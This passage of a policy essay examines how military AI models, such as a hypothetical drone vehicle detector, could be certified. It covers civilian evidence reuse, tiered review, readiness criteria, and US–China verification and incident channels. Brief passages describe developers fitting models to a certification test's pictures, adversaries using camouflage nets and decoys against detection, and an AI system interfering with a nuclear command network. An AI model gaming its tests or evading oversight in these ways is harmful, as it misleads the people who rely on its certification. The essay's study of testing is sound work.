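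All of this depends on **the buyer's access to the evidence**. A summary is enough for most customers, but an armed force should have a contractual right to the full test report, the pictures the model got wrong and a working copy of the model. It could then apply the standards that the FAA uses when it considers reusing military test data for a civil approval. The FAA wants complete records of who ran each test, where and when, and proof that the tested item represents the one it is approving. Similarity to previously approved hardware is not enough, so by that standard the traffic company could not rely on its model's resemblance to one that passed. If the old requirements differ from the new ones, the applicant can compare them line by line and identify what still needs testing.

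### A faster pathway and a bill of materials

Courtney's main proposal is a joint board that would certify AI models at three speeds. Low-risk office tools, such as document summarisers, would get an automated check within 72 hours. Tools that support a mission, such as intelligence aids, would get a 15-day review if another service had already certified them. Autonomous weapons, targeting and other safety-critical systems would need a full assurance case.

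He designed this to stop the US services from repeating each other's work. In his example, the Air Force certifies a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines. The Navy's testers do not even have to read the Air Force's assurance case. A common pathway could prevent this waste. But the 15-day review requires a certificate from another service, so the traffic company's civilian certificate would not qualify.

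The drone model's tier is also unclear. The model is an intelligence aid, which suggests the 15-day review, but its flags go to a targeting staff, which suggests the full assurance case. The choice makes a large difference because a 15-day review limits testing. A range that stages 30 passes a day could fly 450 in that time and, if all were faultless, support a claim of at most one miss in 150 passes. Officials in a hurry would have an incentive to call the model an intelligence aid. A better rule would assign a tier to each use separately, based on the worst plausible result of an error.

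Courtney also proposes an AI bill of materials, a standard package that would travel with a model. It has seven parts:

- a description of the model, its performance and its known biases
- a description of the training and test data, including gaps
- a record of how the developer trained the model
- a list of ready-made models inside it, with their origins and licences
- a list of the software it depends on
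- the results of hostile testing
- the government's rights to use each component

This would be very useful to the force, and a civilian certifier could check most of it without military data. For example, a developer may have built the drone model on a free neural network whose licence forbids commercial use. The army could learn this from the package before it led to a legal dispute. But the package has no separate section for operator trials or past incidents. Contractors would also write the descriptions of the model and its data, so an independent body would need to confirm them. Otherwise, the force would have to rely on the contractors, as the FAA relied on Boeing.

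Courtney reports no trial of the board, the tiers or the bill of materials, and he acknowledges that he has no cost estimate. He also expects the services to resist giving up their authority. To reassure them, he suggests that the board lose its powers if it misses its published deadlines during its first 18 months. Under this rule, a board that met its deadlines would keep its powers even if it approved a bad model.

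### Five gates for readiness

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, start from a different problem. The Pentagon rates the maturity of a technology on a nine-point scale, from basic principles to a system proven in operation. An AI model can reach level seven, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. Browne, an Air Force test pilot, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, would therefore add five criteria, each of which a system would have to satisfy:

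| Criterion | What evaluators would ask about the drone model | Could a civilian certificate help? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Does it behave as the commander intends and within the rules? | Little, because the traffic authority had other intentions |
| Justified confidence | Do tests show that it works well enough for this mission? | Partly, if the certifier releases the results |
| Governance | Who monitors it, records changes and can stop it? | Yes, for the supplier's side |
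| Data readiness | Do the training and test pictures match the places where it will fly? | Yes, by showing which pictures are missing |
| Human readiness | Do the analysts know when to doubt it? | Hardly at all |

The best feature of Browne and Bailey's framework is that a strong result on one criterion does not make up for a weak one. A model trained only on summer pictures would get a low data rating for use in winter, however accurate it was in summer. A commander could still deploy it in an emergency, provided someone had recorded the shortfall and planned for it. Browne and Bailey would also have an independent team make the assessment, because developers tend to be optimistic.

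They say they demonstrate that the framework is feasible, but they do not apply it to any system. They argue that suitable tools, such as simulators, test infrastructure and user surveys, exist or are on the way. They leave others to set the pass marks, so two teams could examine the same drone model and disagree about whether it was ready. They admit that alignment depends partly on judgement and that governance can become box-checking.

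One of their examples shows how a precise requirement can mislead. They suggest that engineers could prove that a system "will not fire unless target is classified as hostile with >99% confidence". The proof would cover only the model's confidence score, and a model can be 99% confident and wrong, as with the panda image misclassified as a gibbon. The force would also need to test how often targets scored above 99% are actually hostile.

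### The file for the drone model

Suppose the traffic company, the certifier and the force all made these additions. The resulting file would have three kinds of entry:

| Evidence | Who could supply it | What it would be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version, settings, software and licences | Civilian certifier | Reusable as it stands, until somebody changes the model |
| Origin and gaps of the training pictures | Civilian certifier, if the company opens its records | Shows the force where to test first |
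| Misses and false flags in video from a mast | Civilian certifier | Background only |
| Response to thousands of pause commands | Civilian certifier | Reusable on the same hardware; the force repeats it with a jammed link |
| Faults that other customers have found | Civilian certifier | Useful if customers report them |
| Detection from the drone over tracks, woods and towns | Military | The core of the file |
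| Resistance to current nets, decoys and jammers | Military | As good as the testers' access and skill |
| Wrong flags that analysts catch on a normal shift | Military | Valid for similar staff and workload |
| Acceptable balance of misses and false flags | Military | Specific to the mission |
| Performance in conditions nobody has tried | Nobody yet | A known gap |
| Resistance to tricks the enemy has not invented | Nobody yet | A known gap |
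| Proof that the model always recognises a civilian vehicle | Nobody yet | A known gap |

The force should keep the three gaps listed in the file so that the commander can compensate for them, for example by requiring a second source before anyone acts on a flag from untested terrain.

Someone in the force still has to write the argument that connects these entries. The FAA's line-by-line comparison would be a good start. For example, it would place "find 95 vehicles in 100 at a junction" beside "find 95 lorries in 100 on a farm track", with a note that the first result doesn't establish the second.

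Some entries could also move from the periphery of the file towards its core if the evidence came from a different civilian use. Most of the civilian evidence is peripheral because the model's certificate concerns road junctions. A certifier of models for search-and-rescue drones would already have tested how well they detect vehicles in woods and fields from useful heights. Those results could go close to the core, although nobody in the tests would have been trying to hide. An armed force looking for reusable evidence might gain more by choosing a civilian use that resembles its own than by asking traffic certifiers to be stricter.

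### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Running these tests one after another would take about two months. To check whether the model finds 95 lorries in 100 in each of five conditions, the force needs about 1,000 passes, or 34 days at 30 a day. An attack by specialists would add three weeks, and work with analysts would add a few shifts. A civilian certificate would save little of this time, because the flights take the longest and the force has to fly them anyway.

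A civilian starting point doesn't guarantee speed either. The Air Force chose a modified airliner, the KC-46, partly to avoid the long process of developing a new aircraft, but the first one still arrived nearly three years late. Browne and Bailey accept that their framework could delay a useful system, and argue that failure in combat would be worse. That argument is persuasive for a model that nominates targets but not for one that formats memos, so some version of Courtney's tiers seems necessary. Additions to the civilian scheme also cost money, and charging suppliers like the traffic company for military tests would drive small ones away, so the force should pay for the evidence that only it needs.

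Developers will train their models to pass whatever test the certifier uses. This does no harm if the test closely resembles the job, since a model that has learned to find lorries in a very wide range of pictures has learned something useful. The problem comes when developers fit a model to the particular pictures in the test. The certifier can keep those secret and replace them regularly, but then outsiders can't repeat the test. Releasing each set after it is retired would let outsiders check old results without helping anyone pass the next test. Registering every attempt would also reveal whether a company had kept trying until it passed by luck.

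Both the company and the force have secrets that complicate certification. The company will not want to hand over training data its competitors want to see, though an assessor could inspect it on the company's premises. The force can't publish its mission, and the enemy could use a public list of the model's failures to decide which nets to print. The certificate therefore needs a public summary and a restricted annex. The FAA has a related arrangement for military equipment whose function it can't easily evaluate, in which the military runs the tests and gives the FAA a written statement that the equipment performs as intended. Having to trust such a statement is a real loss for outsiders, but the responsible official at least has to sign it.

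People who see only a seal could become careless even if the file behind it is excellent, as the experiment with the West Point cadets suggests. The analysts using the drone model would be better off with a short note saying that testers tried the model on open roads by day, that it often missed lorries under trees, and that nobody has tested it in sleet.

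## Could one state rely on another's certificate?

The army that buys the drone model can demand the test report and a working copy of the model in its contract. A neighbouring state that fears being hit by mistake has no such contract, but certificates can make accidental war less likely only if that state believes them. It would need to know that the tests were sound, that the version on the drones is the one that passed, and that the army uses the drones as it claims.

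### What a rival would have to check

To judge the tests, the neighbour would want the results for each kind of terrain, the pictures the model got wrong, and the net patterns that hid lorries from it. The neighbour's army would want the same information to beat the model. A summary that left out the failures would be safe to hand over, but it would show only that the model had passed a test run by the other state's certifier.

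A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof partly solves this problem. The army could use one to prove that a model with a given fingerprint found 95% of the vehicles in a set of pictures, without revealing the model. These proofs need far more computing than running the model does, and somebody still has to choose the pictures. The army could pick easy ones, while the neighbour could pick ones whose scores show which of its camouflage nets work.

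A fingerprint could also show that the drones carry the tested version, if an inspector can compute it from the file on board. The inspector would have to trust that the file supplied by the drone's computer is the one it runs, or take the computer apart, which few armies would allow. After the inspection, a technician could load a different model in minutes.

Nuclear treaties dealt with objects that take much longer to change than software. New START, which limited long-range American and Russian nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026, let each side inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspectors could count a missile's warheads, which were covered to hide their design. Inspectors who visited a drone base 18 times a year would learn only what software the drones ran on those days.

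How the army uses the drones is even harder to observe. The same model can flag targets for an analyst or trigger a munition, and satellite images don't show which it does or how carefully the analyst checks each target.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth suggest several ways around this, including limits on a system's physical characteristics or observable behaviour. A ban on arming small drones, for example, might be possible to check. But that check wouldn't require certifying the model, and the neighbour would learn nothing about how reliable the model is.

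For now, a certificate could not let one state verify another's military AI. States could take the smaller step of telling each other how they test and what has gone wrong. An even smaller step would be to agree on terms and test methods, which is roughly what a group of experts tried to do in 2024.

### What experts from rival countries agreed on

In December 2024, American, Chinese, European and Indian experts completed a white paper on testing military AI. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary published by the Washington think tank CNAS, says they spent nearly two years discussing and revising it in unofficial "track 2" talks. They wanted to find out whether they could agree on how to test weapons and related systems that depend heavily on AI. Earlier meetings of the dialogue had included former officials as well as academics, and some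 participants from Russia.

They agreed on 22 practices. A fuller text of these, *AI MILITARY MODEL PRACTICES FOR TEVV*, groups them into ten on design, five on deployment, and seven on standards, incidents and confidence between states. (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.)

The traffic certificate would fall well short of the experts' standards for testing. They want test conditions as close as possible to those the system will meet, ideally with real-world data. They recognise that armies get few chances to film enemy equipment, so testers may have to add artificial data. Testers should also keep track of where all their data came from.

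The experts ask for less on interpretability. They say testers should choose their methods according to how well people can understand the system, especially if it is an autonomous weapon or a critical decision aid. They do not require that anyone be able to explain how a model reaches its answers. Nobody can find a rule for recognising lorries in the drone model's weights, so its testers would presumably have to rely more on test flights.

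Testers should also determine to what extent operators can supervise a system under operational conditions, so that people remain responsible for targeting decisions. This goes beyond ISO/IEC's specification on controllability.

Testing should continue until the system leaves service, and the system should be tested again before each move to a different operational environment. An update may get a lighter test than the original system. The experts want armed forces to plan in advance how they will update models in the field, including which updates tactical units may make themselves. They single out systems that keep learning in service, because these can drift into untested states and give attackers new ways to attack.

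Their most demanding practice requires that errors by language models in critical decision aids and weapon controls stay within "negligible limits". The testers have to specify those limits.

The experts set no pass marks of their own, so an army could follow all 22 practices, learn that its model misses half the lorries, and still field it. They also don't name a body to check the tests or give a method for finding out whether a particular system followed the practices.

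A pass mark would have been much harder to agree on. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes a senior official describing unofficial US–China talks in which a Chinese official proposed a "75% safety level". When the Americans asked whether he would accept a 25% risk of an accident, he asked, possibly joking, whether the accident would mean one dead American.

The white paper is not binding on any government. The experts only ask governments to consider which practices a binding agreement could include and how to enforce it. They also advise states to follow the precautionary principle, which means caution, pause and review, until they have more experience. Hegseth took nearly the opposite view in his AI strategy thirteen months later.

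### Agreeing on terms and test methods

Even agreeing on terms has been slow. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks on AI in national security since 2019. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the two teams decided to write parallel glossaries so that each could see what the other meant. China Daily describes the result, published in August 2024, as a "shared" glossary, although each team wrote its own. More than a year later, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025), the two sides still had no mutually agreed version. The Chinese experts had begun to say more concretely what they meant by "meaningful human control", a term the Americans did not use.

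Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that another aim was to understand why the two sides define terms differently. That seems more realistic than agreeing on common definitions, and it may be more useful to a negotiator.

Test methods could be easier to share, because each side can use the same method and keep its results to itself. *MAD problem*, a magazine article, suggests sharing methods for testing whether models behave dangerously. The white paper also calls for governments to coordinate military testing with civilian standards. CAICT could help, because an American laboratory could apply CAICT's published scoring formulas to American models without disclosing the results. But CAICT has much less to offer on the drone model.

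Sheehan argued in 2022 that an early understanding of how Chinese institutions approach these questions could help governments that might soon be negotiating over autonomous weapons. Those negotiations have since taken place at the UN and between Washington and Beijing. The best evidence for his point is the word "controllable", which Chinese policymakers often use to mean the country's sovereign control over a technology. A negotiator who had studied CAICT's certificates would know to ask whether the word had that meaning in a draft.

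However, she would learn little from CAICT about the Chinese armed forces. In his 2026 guide to Chinese counterparts, Sheehan recommends the internet regulator, the CAC, for talks on mandatory testing, and CAICT's parent ministry for talks on practical applications and industry standards. He suggests that China's economic planning commission or the foreign ministry's arms-control department lead the delegation. He recommends no military body, and says none was in the Chinese delegation to the 2024 AI talks. He also warns that the people best placed to talk to Americans often lack real power. His 2022 argument therefore holds up for civilian testing and vocabulary, but only weakly for weapons.

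### Exchanging practices and reports of accidents

The white paper calls for states to publish more about how they test, such as their criteria for deciding how rigorous a test should be and how severe an accident is. Because the PLA publishes so little about its testing, an exchange with the United States would be rather one-sided at first.

They also suggest common standards for investigating "high consequence incidents". States would have to settle which incidents qualify, whether an investigation could extend beyond national jurisdiction, and how to protect classified information. CAICT could contribute its experience with civilian faults, but it would not have the records of a naval accident.

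Good certificates could make such reports more important. In the earlier example of the two navies in the strait, with invented figures, a crewless boat turns towards the destroyer by mistake on one night in 1,000, and because its navy is really attacking on one night in 10,000. Ten out of eleven turns are accidents, so the destroyer's captain has good reason to hold his fire.

Better testing cuts the mistakes to one night in 100,000. The captain now sees a tenth as many alarming turns, a large gain, but ten out of eleven are attacks. If he believes the certificate, he should be quicker to shoot, and the next malfunction is more likely to end in a battle. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* distinguishes measures that make AI-powered military crises less likely from those that limit the harm when one happens. The navies would need both reliable boats and a message that the captain would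 believe.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Their previous attempt to talk, in Switzerland in 2024, had gone badly. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that a large American delegation came to discuss the dangers of AI, but the Chinese side dismissed the fear of runaway AI as academic and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

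That November, Presidents Biden and Xi nevertheless agreed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments because it could break into computer systems. In May, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the two sides would work on keeping such models away from "non-state bad actors", which is not a military aim.

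Two more meetings between Trump and Xi followed, and the two governments described them differently:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents"; AI must stay under human control |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | People must be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and AI must not act autonomously in major military actions | The two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control |

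In the September announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), neither government says whether a military accident counts as an incident. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) describes the original American proposal as a way to report "AI-related national security incidents", which could include military accidents. She points out that the arrangements include no means of enforcement or verification, and sees them as confidence-building measures like those of the Cold War. A week before the September summit, American and Chinese security experts had urged both governments to prepare for military cases. Their example, reported in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), is an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network, which could leave leaders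 only minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked.

The Shenzhen agreement clearly concerns military AI, but the evidence for it is a television interview. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement on CNBC the next day. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (VOA) reports that no written statement released after the talks mentions it. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz, in Czech) adds that China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems.

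Bessent's version would permit a great deal even if Xi accepted every word of it. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to confirm each attack or could approve the whole operation. If approving the operation is enough, a president who ordered a bombing campaign would meet the condition before a machine nominated the first of 1,000 targets. The drone model would comply under either reading, because a person decides how to respond to what it flags.

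Little more is known about the channel. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the dialogue to include an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that Trump announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November without giving details. Eight days later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. It is also unclear whether the dialogue has formally met.

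Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that the US and China would each first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. For the channel to help in the strait, the navies would also have to report their own malfunctions to each other within minutes, even though the other navy is the one most likely to exploit them.

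### Would better tests make better weapons?

A sceptic could object that a state shouldn't help a rival find faults in the rival's weapons. If American testers explained how they found that a drone model loses track of lorries in sleet, Chinese engineers could look for the same fault in their own model and fix it, making American lorries easier for Chinese drones to find. Jeffrey Ding, the translator of ChinAI, makes the related point in *MAD problem* that it is hard to distinguish data used to monitor AI safety from information that matters for developing AI.

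Reliable weapons can also be destabilising. CNAS (2021) warns that even AI that works properly could speed up combat until people can't follow it. Both Chinese and American scholars have raised this worry. A state with a dependable automated force might also be more willing to use it.

The reply is that each side also suffers from the other's accidents. "Nobody wants a weapon system to do something it wasn't intended to do," the official quoted by DefenseScoop said. CNAS (2026) calls military AI the most tractable subject for US–China talks because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. During the Cold War, American scientists told the Soviet Union about technology for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

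That precedent is encouraging, but a lock on a warhead doesn't make the warhead more destructive, whereas a better test for finding lorries helps a state build a better targeting drone. The sceptic's objection therefore applies mainly to tests of detection and camouflage, and much less to tests of control. The two navies could safely compare how they check that a boat stops when its radio link fails, without revealing how their boats recognise a destroyer.
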